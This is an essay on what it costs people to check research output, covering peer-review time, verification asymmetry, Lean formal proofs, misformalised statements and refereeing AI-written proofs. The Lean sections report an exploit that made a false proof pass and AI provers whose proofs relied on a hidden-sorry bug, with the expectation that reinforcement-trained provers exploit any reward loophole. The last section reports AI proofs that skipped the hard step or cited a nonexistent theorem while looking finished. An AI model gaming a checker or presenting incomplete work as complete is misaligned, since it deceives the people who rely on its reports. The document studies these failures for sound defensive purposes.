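# What it costs people to check different kinds of research output

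## What checking a research result involves and how its cost is counted

Verifying a research result means finding out whether it holds. Scientists referee papers before publication, rerun each other's code, repeat experiments and read proofs line by line. The effort depends heavily on the kind of result. When a mathematician writes a proof in a language that a program can check, a person may need only a few minutes to read the statement of the theorem. An expert may need days to decide whether a comparison between two methods was fair or what a surprising finding means.

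These differences matter more now that AI systems can write papers, proofs and code faster than people can read them. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates the reviewing for the 2026 conference at about 184,000 expert hours.

That total assumes two hours per review, but journal reviewers report more. In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) cite three surveys in which reviewers reported 5, 6 and 8.5 hours. They used 6 hours to estimate that journal reviewing took roughly 130 million hours in 2020. In *Scientific sinkhole*, LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 308 reviewers and found a median of 4 hours for a first review and 2 for a revised manuscript. *The political economy of academic publishing*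 (2021) reports an average of 7.35 hours among the Austrian social scientists it surveyed. All of these are people's own estimates, and Aczel and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how long they work. The surveys also don't measure what the reviews achieved, but they agree well enough to put a journal review somewhere between half a working day and a full one.

### Why hours alone say little

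*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial in which 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, each received three test papers with nine major and five minor methodological errors planted in each. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of such trials, reports that reviewers without special training spent an average of 108.5 minutes on the third paper, and those with training spent 116.9.

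Suppose that half of all papers contain one serious error, that a reviewer has a one-in-three chance of spotting it, and that reviewers never raise false alarms. Out of 100 papers, one reviewer passes the 50 sound ones and about 33 of the flawed ones. A paper that passes therefore has a 60% chance of being sound, up from 50% before review. A second reviewer's pass raises this to 69%. Getting above 95% takes eight reviewers, or roughly 15 hours at the pace of the trial. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers miss errors independently of each other. In the trial, they noticed biased randomization (a flaw in how a study assigns patients to treatments) more often than any other error, and they were particularly poor at spotting errors about the context of the study. If everyone overlooks the same kind of error, the eighth reviewer adds very little, and 95% may be out of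 reach however many reviewers read the paper.

Verification cost should be defined as the expert time, plus any computing or laboratory cost, needed to reach a stated confidence that a claim holds. A figure such as "two hours" is incomplete because it omits how much confidence the check provides. "Two hours to catch a third of the major errors" comes close to meeting the definition.

The human part of the cost is measured in reviewer-hours. One reviewer-hour is an hour of work by a person competent to judge the claim. Requiring competence limits who can do the checking. Bogner and Verdecchia (2026) surveyed 120 reviewers for *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, and 64 of them named papers too far from their expertise as a frequent obstacle to reviewing well.

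A stated confidence also has to cover two kinds of mistake, since a checker can accept a false claim or reject a true one. If only the first kind counted, a checker could reject everything and spend no time. Nie and Ye (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, limit how many valid solutions the system may wrongly discard, then minimise the number of invalid ones that reach a human. Their method cut human reviews of invalid solutions by an average of 46% compared with methods that take a vote among automated judgments. Both sides of the comparison worked under the same limit, so the 46% is a real saving in human work and not the result of allowing more valid solutions to be discarded.

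### Building a check, using it, and machine time

Some checks take a long time to set up but little time to use. If building a check takes B reviewer-hours and each use takes u, then checking n outputs takes B + nu reviewer-hours, or B/n + u per output. Suppose a team spends 40 hours writing tests for a programming problem, and a person then needs three minutes to look over the result for each submitted program. The average time per program is a little over four hours with ten submissions and just over three minutes with ten thousand. The setup time can be spread this way only if all the submissions answer the same question. A research paper often addresses a question of its own, in which case n is 1 and all the setup time goes into checking a single result.

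Machine time should be listed in a separate column from human time. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts a paper's claims, compares them with the literature and the paper's code, runs the code where it can, and writes a report for a human reviewer. They timed master's and PhD students with reviewing experience on 36 papers, mostly in machine learning. Three students reviewed each paper: one unaided, one with a report from Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and one with a FactReview report. The last column is the number of issues found divided by the time taken.

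| Condition | Human minutes per paper | Known issues found | Issues per reviewer-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 95.6 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| With a Codex report | 33.7 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| With a FactReview report | 24.8 | 9.4 | 22.7 |

The human minutes include reading the report and checking its evidence. They exclude the machine's own work, which was budgeted at up to an hour per paper. That work cost an average of $3.20 per paper in model calls, and $14.40 in total for papers where the system completed an experiment. Adding the machine's hour to the student's 25 minutes would make the assisted review look almost as slow as the unaided one, even though nobody has to wait for the machine. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because annotators compiled the list of known issues starting from claims that FactReview's own software had extracted, so problems of the kind it looks for were more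 likely to be on the list.

Machine checks also make errors. In a larger test on 300 papers, annotators judged 3,050 claims flawed or doubtful, and FactReview marked 207 of them (6.8%) as supported. A person who trusts its "supported" label saves time but risks accepting such claims. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, also tested AI reviewers with planted errors, putting 100 into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that all the systems missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. He did not measure false positives, each of which a person has to look at before dismissing, so we can't yet calculate how many reviewer-hours it takes to catch the 71 errors.

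### The work inside a check

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, breaks the checking of a paper into six steps. The checker has to:

1. find the central claims;
2. locate the evidence offered for each one;
3. recover the assumptions behind the argument, including those the author never wrote down;
4. test whether the evidence really supports the claims;
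5. judge whether the methods suit the question;
6. keep track of the limitations, contradictions and open questions that qualify the result.

Yue and colleagues' check of a paper on generating three-dimensional city scenes from text shows what these steps can involve. Their system found 116 checkable claims in the paper. One was that a single module accounts for most of the quality of the scenes, but this conflicts with the paper's own ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. Removing that module worsened the image-quality score by 4.49 points, while removing a texture-enhancement step worsened it by 15.38. A careful reader could have caught this by comparing the claim with the numbers, but could not have caught a second problem by reading. The paper claims that a user's text controls the look of the scene, which assumes that the text reaches the part of the program that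 draws the textures. When the system ran the code with "university campus" and then with "industrial district", that part received identical descriptions.

Few reviewers go through all six steps for every claim, and they choose which checks to make. The 60 papers that the team annotated in full contain 7,300 claims, about 120 each. At the unaided pace of 95.6 minutes per paper, a reviewer would have about 47 seconds for each claim. In a separate exercise, students listed the claims themselves and judged each one. They found about two thirds of the claims and marked 53.6% of those as unverified.

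Readers also have to repeat each other's work. Ma observes that an author works out once how the claims, evidence and assumptions fit together, then compresses this structure into prose, and every later reader has to reconstruct it. The total effort of checking a paper therefore grows with the number of people who need to rely on it, unless they are willing to trust each other's checks. Ma proposes that authors publish the structure alongside the paper.

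Ma also separates three questions that a referee usually answers together. Validity is whether the evidence, methods and assumptions support the claim, novelty is whether the field already knew it, and significance is whether it matters and to whom. In the survey by Bogner and Verdecchia, 101 of the 120 reviewers cited weak methods as a frequent reason for rejecting a paper, 76 cited an unclear contribution or motivation, and 67 cited a lack of novelty. Reviewers can therefore reject a paper for reasons other than its validity.

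In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. Arbuzov and colleagues built a simulation based on those experiments to estimate the effect of adding reviewers. In the simulation, papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% are accepted 74% of the time with three reviews, which take six hours in total, and 90% of the time with eight reviews, which take sixteen. These figures show how reliability increases with reviewing time, but they measure it against reviewers' shared opinion of a paper's quality, which could be wrong about whether the paper's claims are true.

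Ma thinks that validity often takes more work to check than novelty or significance. A reviewer who knows the field can form a first view of novelty and significance from the abstract and a figure, but checking validity means following long chains of reasoning through the evidence and methods, which involves nearly all of the six steps. Ma argues this without measuring it, and compares a first impression of novelty with a thorough check of validity. A thorough check of novelty also takes work. In FactReview, comparison with the literature cost $1.17 of the $3.20 spent on model calls, the largest share, while the checks on theory and experimental design cost $0.83. Running the experiments added $10.30 per paper where it succeeded. On these figures, Ma's ranking holds when checking validity includes redoing some of the work, but is less certain when it only means reading.

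### Checking compared with producing

The effort of checking a result is more informative when compared with the effort of producing it. Asymmetry of verification is the difference between the two, in either direction. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) did much to popularize the term in AI and illustrates it with everyday cases. Solving a sudoku requires trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a finished grid only requires looking over its 27 rows, columns and boxes. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, because the obvious check is to add them again. (Redoing only the last ten columns would take a ninetieth of the work, but would reveal almost nothing about the other 890.) Checking a claim about diet can take far more effort than making it. Anyone can claim in one sentence that eating only bison and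 broccoli is good for people, but testing that on a general population would take years.

The gap between the effort of producing something and the effort of checking it depends on the exact claim as well as on the object. Wei's example is a large website, which takes engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly see is working. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives software as an example of the opposite, since showing that a program has no security holes can require a full audit. Both are right, because "it works" and "it is secure" are different claims about the same code. The paper also measured the gap on BrowseComp, a test made of facts that are hard to find on the web. The AI model GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls (searches and similar steps) to find a candidate answer and 18 to check one. People disagree about whether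 checking is generally easier than producing.

People can also change the asymmetry by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a competition problem and good test cases for a coding problem, which are the B in the formula above. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, people can check many answers against a list of famous players but still have to look up the obscure ones.

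Wei then lists five properties that make a task easy to verify for the purpose of training AI:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Fast to verify:** checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalable to verify:** many solutions can go through the check at once.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting right from wrong.

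From these he draws what he calls verifier's law, which is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy its solutions are to check, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task whose answers are easy to check. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as he acknowledges, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few hard-to-verify benchmarks on which to test whether AI is harder to train on such tasks.

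Wei is writing about training, where a program does the checking many thousands of times. When a specialist does the checking, an hour is about a thousand times longer than the "few seconds" standard, but it is little time for an important result. Sometimes a program scores a million answers overnight, but the people who want to use the scores still have to work out whether they measure the right thing.

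### A paper with six claims

One invented example will make the differences between kinds of claim easier to follow. An AI system has written a machine-learning paper about training image classifiers on data in which some of the labels are wrong. Its method is a rule that gives less weight to images it suspects of being mislabelled. The paper makes six claims:

1. **A lemma.** If fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the average weight on mislabelled images falls with every pass through the data.
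2. **Working code.** The released program implements the rule as the paper describes it.
3. **A reported accuracy.** A classifier trained with the rule labels 91.2% of the images in a standard test set correctly.
4. **A win over a baseline.** The best existing method, the baseline, reaches 89.8% on the same test set, so the new rule is better by 1.4 percentage points.
5. **A sound design.** The experiments can show what the rule contributes, because nothing else differed between the runs and no information from the test images leaked into training.
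6. **An explanation.** The rule works because it makes the classifier ignore mislabelled images.

Some of these can be true while others are false. Every rerun may reproduce the 91.2% figure even though the baseline would have matched it if its settings had been chosen more carefully. The lemma may be correct even though the improvement comes from something else, such as the rule slowing down training in a way that would also have helped on perfectly labelled data.

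## Formal proofs: a program checks the steps, people check the statement

The lemma is the best candidate for machine checking among the six claims in the invented paper. The authors could write a formal proof of it in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. AI companies have mostly used a proof assistant named Lean for their recent results in mathematics. Checking the steps then takes computer time, but a person still has to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the lemma in the paper. That can take minutes or days, depending on how many new definitions the formal statement uses.

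### What Lean does with a proof

Fermat's Last Theorem is a good first example because its statement is short: no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. One way to write it in Lean is:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ)
    (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z) (hn : 2 < n) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads Mathlib, the main community library of formal definitions and theorems. The theorem states that if x, y, z and n are natural numbers (ℕ, the whole numbers from 0 upwards), x, y and z are positive, and n is greater than 2, then the two sides are unequal. The proof goes after `:= by`. Here that is just `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean treat the theorem as proved for now.

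A person has to read the three lines from `theorem` to `:=`. They should also check the earlier lines in the file, because any of those can change the meaning of a symbol or add an assumption. They can skip the proof, however long it is.

Once someone replaces `sorry` with a real proof, the check has three stages:

1. The elaborator, a large and complicated part of Lean, runs the author's commands, fills in the details that the author left out and produces a fully explicit version of the proof.
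2. The kernel, a much smaller program, checks every step of the explicit version against the rules of Lean's logic. If a bug in the elaborator produces a bad step, the kernel should reject it.
3. The user types `#print axioms fermat`, and Lean lists everything that the proof assumes without proving it.

Most mathematics in Lean assumes three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known to be non-empty. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, as they do when they say 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number. If any step was skipped with `sorry`, even in a minor lemma that the proof uses only indirectly, Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof also includes `sorryAx`.

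This is enough when the author is honest. It is less safe when the author is a stranger or an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted, because the commands in a proof file can perform arbitrary actions when they run, as Lean's reference manual warns. In the discussion thread started by Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, one participant recalls that in 2023 a Lean user built a proof of a contradiction that the axiom list did not reveal.

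The manual's "gold standard" for such cases is a tool called comparator. It takes two files, one with the trusted statement and one with the submitted proof. According to its page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, a pass guarantees that the submitted theorem has the same statement as the trusted one, uses only the permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the kernel itself is correct. Users can rely less on that assumption by also running nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, because a false proof would then have to pass both. Lean's Kernel Arena, which tests rival checkers, lists more than a dozen, in languages from Haskell to assembly. Nanoda's listed running time is 16 minutes, against 33.7 minutes for the official kernel, so the second check adds little time.

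### A false proof that Lean marked as correct

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows why the axiom list matters. It presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean 4.33.1 displayed with the check marks of a finished proof.

The trick uses a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of extracting part of a string and the compiled code that does it. When a program requests one byte at an extremely large position, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. The `native_decide` command lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. The researchers could therefore use the definition to prove that the extracted piece was empty, and the compiled code to prove that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". This makes an empty string equal to a non-empty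 one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel worked correctly. `native_decide` adds an axiom stating that the compiled answer is right, and the kernel checked the proof using that axiom. The false proof's axiom list has four entries, the standard three and one with `native_decide` in its name. Anyone who expected only the standard three would have noticed the fourth in seconds, and comparator rejects it unless the user has permitted it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later.

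Participants in Rute's thread also list a real bug in the kernel. Mario Carneiro found it in May 2025 while writing an independent checker, and the developers have since patched it. A different bug let a proof-search command close a goal with a hidden `sorry` and no warning. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman trace at least three of the proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any such loophole that raises their reward. That is a good reason to run comparator and a second kernel on every proof an AI system submits. With both checks, a false step is probably a much smaller risk than a wrong statement.

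### The falling cost of writing formal proofs

For decades few people wrote formal proofs because they took so long. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a 40-hour working week. AI reduced this time in stages. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalised a large part of the theory behind machine learning. People planned the proofs, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote them. The 30,000 lines took about 500 hours of supervised work, or about 60 lines an hour.

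Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a project a few months later, in August 2026, in which a team of Claude agents formalised the theorem in 11 days with almost no human supervision. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other Lean, and occasionally suggested priorities. The agents followed the known argument of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, broke it into smaller theorems on a shared platform, and usually checked that each new statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. The final proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, and Anthropic says the run produced about six billion output tokens (the chunks of text that a model writes).

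In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) compares this with an old rule of thumb for formalising by hand. At 40 hours for a page of a textbook and 20 times that for a page of research, the 166-page paper would take 132,800 person-hours, nearly 8,000 times the model's 17 hours.

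That comparison overstates the machine's advantage. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are elapsed time for a system that may have done a lot of work in parallel. A commenter on Cook's post put the computing bill at one or two million dollars, which would make the saving in money closer to tenfold, but gave no source. The amount of expert time saved is much more certain, and that is what matters to a reviewer.

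### Rechecking Fermat

When the last proof was finished, the platform marked the final theorem as "Proved". The check was not yet complete, because the platform had compiled each proof separately and assumed the theorems it depended on. The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later they built everything as a single project, set up to fail if the final theorem used any `sorry` or any axiom beyond the standard three. They then ran comparator and nanoda on the released files, and both accepted the proof.

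A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 GiB of memory, or about 560 core-hours. That is far more than a laptop can manage, but a sceptic can rent such a machine and doesn't need to know any number theory. Specialists needed months to check Wiles's original prose argument.

Rebuilding the proof takes little effort only as long as the old version of Lean still runs. Moving the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair.

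The formal proof also has 13 million lines, which at 40 lines to a printed page would make it around 2,500 times as long as Wiles's 129-page paper. Much of that length comes from material that isn't in the paper. Wiles could cite earlier theorems that Claude had to prove from the ground up, at least in the special cases needed. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of lines the agents had written elsewhere, and 2.5 million of the total are generated boilerplate. A tidier proof would be shorter but no easier for a person to check, since nobody has to read it either way.

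### When Lean proves the wrong thing

A formal statement that does not say what the original mathematical statement says is a misformalisation. The kernel can't detect one, because it never sees the original. Here is a complete example, with a valid proof:

```lean
theorem root_two_is_a_fraction :
    ∃ x y : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ x ^ 2 - 2 * y ^ 2 = 0 :=
  ⟨1, 1, by norm_num⟩
```

The second line is the theorem that there are positive natural numbers x and y with x² − 2y² = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, x/y would then equal √2, which is impossible because no fraction equals √2. Lean accepts the theorem with x = 1 and y = 1. The natural numbers don't include −1, so Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero. The left side, 1 − 2, is therefore 0, and the equation holds.

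The proof passes every check described above. The kernel accepts it, the axiom list is clean, and comparator would confirm that the statement matches the trusted file if that file contains the same mistake. Replacing ℕ with ℤ, the integers, where 1 − 2 is −1, fixes the mistake, as does writing the equation as `x ^ 2 = 2 * y ^ 2`. Both corrected statements are false, so nobody could prove them.

The same convention can also make a true statement false. On paper, a − b + b always equals a, but for natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. This kind of error wastes the prover's time, whereas an error that makes the statement too easy produces a proof that looks like a success. Lean also sets both 2/0 and the square root of −1 to 0, because its functions have to return a value for every input.

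Programs can search for these traps. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers and ran them on 13 versions of five collections of problems, about 10,000 statements, many of them duplicates. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, including 796 warnings about natural-number subtraction and 1,518 about division by zero. A person needs to look at most of them, but 398 came with a machine-checked proof that something was wrong. Half of those 398 came from one collection whose problems were written as axioms, so a prover could "solve" a problem by citing it.

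### The kinds of mistake people make

The largest study of these errors comes from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open and solved problems written in Lean. In *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) sorted 291 corrected errors into six types. The examples come from their descriptions of the fixes.

| Where the error began | Type | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
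| Translation into Lean | Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced bracket changes what a formula means |
| Translation into Lean | Semantic | 103 | Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero |
| Translation into Lean | Misrepresentation | 140 | The formal version omits an assumption that the text states |
| Unstated detail in the source | Implicit convention | 23 | The source means "for all large enough N" but omits it |
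| The source itself | Reporting | 15 | A later text drops a "≤" from the original problem |
| The source itself | Mathematical | 1 | The problem as printed is trivial without a missing bound |

About 87% of these errors arose when clear text was translated into Lean, so a careful reader who knows Lean could have found them by comparing the two versions. Finding the rest also required knowledge of the field, and sometimes of the problem's history, so a Lean expert from another area of mathematics would struggle.

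Erdős Problem 124, a question about writing whole numbers as sums, shows how such an error can affect a published result. In late 2025 an AI prover called Aristotle proved the version in Formal Conjectures. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until the prover found a trivial proof. Firsching and colleagues mention only an unintended extra assumption, which the proof turned out not to use. The proof also settles the intended problem if that assumption was the only flaw, but not if the formulation was too easy in another way as well. Lean can't determine which is the case, so a mathematician has to compare the formal statement with Erdős's own wording.

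### How often statements are wrong

Even careful experts make these mistakes. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand (*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, 2026). They reviewed each statement in depth for wrong edge cases and missing assumptions, then asked two AI models to audit the results. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50.

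With a sample of 50, the true error rate after human review could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%. The specialists were working on some of the hardest statements anyone has formalised, so the error rate should be lower for simpler ones. Still, confidence in a formal result is limited by the check on its statement. If one careful review leaves a fifth of statements wrong, even a near-perfect kernel gives only about 80% confidence that the intended theorem holds.

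For seven other papers, the audits showed that the theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem gives a bound that includes the logarithm of a quantity. When the quantity is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails, so the theorem must assume that the quantity is at least 2. The mathematicians who wrote the paper surely knew this, but Lean requires the assumption to be stated.

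Formal Conjectures had a similar record. Browning and colleagues counted 3,604 statements in it on 2 October 2026 and 511 merged fixes for misformalisations, about one for every seven statements. (Firsching and colleagues count 7,559 because they include nearly 3,000 supporting statements, such as tests.) These fixes cover only the errors that people have found. An audit of 100 of the collection's solved and supporting statements gives a better idea of how many remain. It found 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Only three of these made the claim weaker and so risked a false success, while four were impossible to prove.

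Older collections had more mismatches between the formal and informal versions of problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found mismatches in more than half of a set of 488 competition problems that researchers had used for years to measure AI provers.

AI systems now write many of the statements too, and the newest do it far better than those of a year ago. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections as real errors. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had 54 translations rejected between them, but a closer AI review, itself tested against human judgments, found real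 errors in only four. Textbook statements rarely need new definitions, so these rates probably don't carry over to research papers.

AI auditors have also improved. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on detecting misformalisations, it caught 91% of the errors but raised about three false alarms per error. In the Annals project, newer models found problems in 18 of 50 statements that people had already reviewed. At that rate, an AI audit is well worth a reviewer's time. It makes most sense after a human review because it catches mistakes reviewers missed.

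### How much a person has to read

The Fermat proof uses thousands of definitions that Claude wrote for objects such as modular curves and Galois representations. Nobody has to check these definitions to trust the theorem. If Claude had defined a modular curve wrongly, its theorems about modular curves would be about some other object, but the kernel would still have checked every step from the axioms to the conclusion. A wrong definition inside a proof can make the proof harder or impossible to complete, but it can't make the kernel accept a false conclusion.

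The reader has to check the definitions used in the final statement, then the definitions those rely on, until they reach terms they already trust. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the reader soon reaches whole numbers, addition and powers. The Anthropic team also derived Mathlib's version of the theorem from its own, so a reader can rely on a statement that other people had examined long before.

Anyone who wants to use an intermediate result separately also needs to check its statement, including the definitions, as they would for the final theorem. Claude proved restricted versions of several famous theorems, just strong enough for this argument, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general ones.

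A short statement can also take a long time to check. Formal Conjectures states a 1974 conjecture by Robin Hartshorne, about geometric objects called vector bundles, in about four lines. To check those lines, a reader has to know how the collection defines "vector bundle", "rank" and "split". An error in any of these definitions could make the formal statement trivial or false.

One such error was in the definition of polynomial growth, a property of some groups in algebra. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements reachable in n steps is at most C·nᵈ for some fixed C and d. The first version in Formal Conjectures required this for every natural number n, including 0. Exactly one element, the starting point, is reachable in zero steps, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. The definition therefore forced d to be 0, which made the bound a constant and excluded every infinite group, even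 the integers, the standard example of polynomial growth. The corrected version requires n to be greater than 0.

Trying to prove that the integers satisfy the definition would reveal this, even if a close reading didn't. Firsching and colleagues encourage contributors to supply such tests with each new definition, and more than a third of the statements in the collection are tests or basic facts of this kind. They also regularly run AI provers on the open problems. When a prover succeeds, people inspect the result and usually find a mistake in the statement.

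Checking a statement is therefore setup work, the B in the earlier formula, and the community can share it. Once people have agreed on a formal version of an open problem, they can test any number of claimed proofs against it with almost no further reading. The public leaderboard LeanEval works this way. Reservoir's *lean eval* describes a layout in which the organisers control the statement file and solvers write only in their own files. The Navier–Stokes result benefited too, because OpenAI used a statement already in Formal Conjectures, changing only imports, labels and notation. That statement covers two of the four versions of the problem whose proof would count as a solution. A reader can see from the statement, without opening the proof, that both versions involve an outside force acting on the fluid.

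The Annals project suggests that formal statements now take longer to produce than formal proofs. The team spent ten months writing and reviewing 50 statements, including adding missing definitions to Mathlib. Within seven weeks of the release, outside groups had submitted accepted formal proofs for 40 of them. They had the published proofs to work from, but a few years ago formalizing even those would have taken an enormous amount of labour.

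Most research mathematics is harder to state formally than those 50 theorems. Browning and colleagues rated 207 Annals papers by how hard their main theorems would be to write in Lean. For 40 papers, Mathlib already had every definition needed. For 30, formalizing the definitions alone would be a major research project. Theorems in large areas such as symplectic geometry mostly still can't be stated in Lean, so for now even a perfect prover couldn't work on them.

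In the thread that Rute started, Timothy Chow says the community can agree in advance on a formal statement of a famous conjecture. But he thinks the average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of a lemma in an ordinary preprint matches the text, even if the author is honest and helpful.

The lemma in the invented paper is of this second kind. It concerns the average weight that a new rule gives to mislabelled images, so its formal statement needs definitions of the data, the rule, the weights and a pass through the data. None of these would be in Mathlib in the form the paper uses. Someone formalizing the lemma would also soon discover that it is false as written, because it allows the case where no labels are wrong. With no mislabelled images to average over, Lean would compute the average as 0/0, which it sets to 0, and an average that stays at 0 can't fall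 with every pass. Adding the assumption that at least one label is wrong fixes this.

A mismatch between the formal rule and the one in the released program would be more serious. Suppose the Lean definition updates the weights after each pass, while the program updates them after each small batch of images. The lemma could then be proved and still not apply to the method that produced the paper's results. Someone who understands both Lean and machine learning has to compare the definition with the paper and the code to rule this out, which could easily take longer than reading a one-page proof.

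## Proofs in ordinary prose, and what correctness leaves open

Most mathematicians still write their proofs in prose, and the invented paper would probably prove its lemma that way too. A referee then has to do the checking that Lean's kernel does for a formal proof, with much less information, because a prose proof leaves out most of its steps. Phrases such as "by a standard argument" stand for reasoning that the author expects an expert to supply.

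A referee usually reads the statement and the overall plan, then looks for the few difficult steps. To check one, the referee fills in the missing reasoning and tries the claim on simple or extreme cases. If the step relies on a published theorem, they also have to look it up and confirm that its conditions hold.

One wrong step does more damage in a proof than in most other research. If one of five experiments in a paper is flawed, the other four still provide some evidence. A proof with one false lemma may establish nothing, because everything after the lemma depends on it. The referee often can't tell whether the author will repair the step quickly, or at all.

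The best-known case is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he announced in June 1993. A journal divided the manuscript of about 200 pages among six referees. One of them, Nicholas Katz, spent July and August checking his part line by line with another mathematician, Luc Illusie, and sent Wiles many questions. Wiles could answer most of them quickly. About two months in, Katz asked about a step that was supposed to limit the size of an object called a Selmer group, and the answer didn't hold up. Wiles needed about another year to get around the gap, with help from his former student Richard Taylor.

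Most of the effort in a check like this goes into steps that turn out to be correct. Katz couldn't have skipped them without already knowing where the error was.

### What it takes to referee proofs by AI

The best evidence on refereeing AI-written proofs comes from First Proof, a series of tests that a group of mathematicians started in February 2026. The problems come from mathematicians' own research. Each has a proof that is not yet public, so an AI system can't look it up.

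The first batch had ten problems. Anyone could attempt them for a week, and *First Proof* (2026), which introduced them, set no formal grading scheme. OpenAI tried all ten with an unreleased model. Its staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. Six days after the company shared the proofs, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gave five of them a high chance of being correct and listed several others as still under review. OpenAI had at first thought its proof for problem 2 was also likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

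The organisers ran the second batch themselves. They gave four AI systems ten new problems and 24 hours, with no human help. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how about 30 specialists graded the 39 solutions (one system failed to produce a solution to one problem). Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and the editors then settled on one of four verdicts:

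- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining objections are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the referee is so sure an expert could fix the errors that nobody would need to check the fix.
- **Major revisions:** the approach may work, but repairing it takes significant work and someone would have to review the result.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The boundary between minor and major revisions therefore depends on how much work verification takes. A proof passes if the referee has no work left to do on it.

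Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. Of the 22 that fell short, five came with an admission that they were incomplete, and a reader could have mistaken up to 17 for finished proofs.

Many of these failed in a way that makes refereeing slow. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI systems often wrote out the routine parts in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest step. One solution to a geometry problem cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. In a problem about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real result that holds "almost everywhere", which allows a negligible set of exceptions, but stated and used it as if it held everywhere. The main difficulty of the problem was handling those exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert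 would have trouble finding this error.

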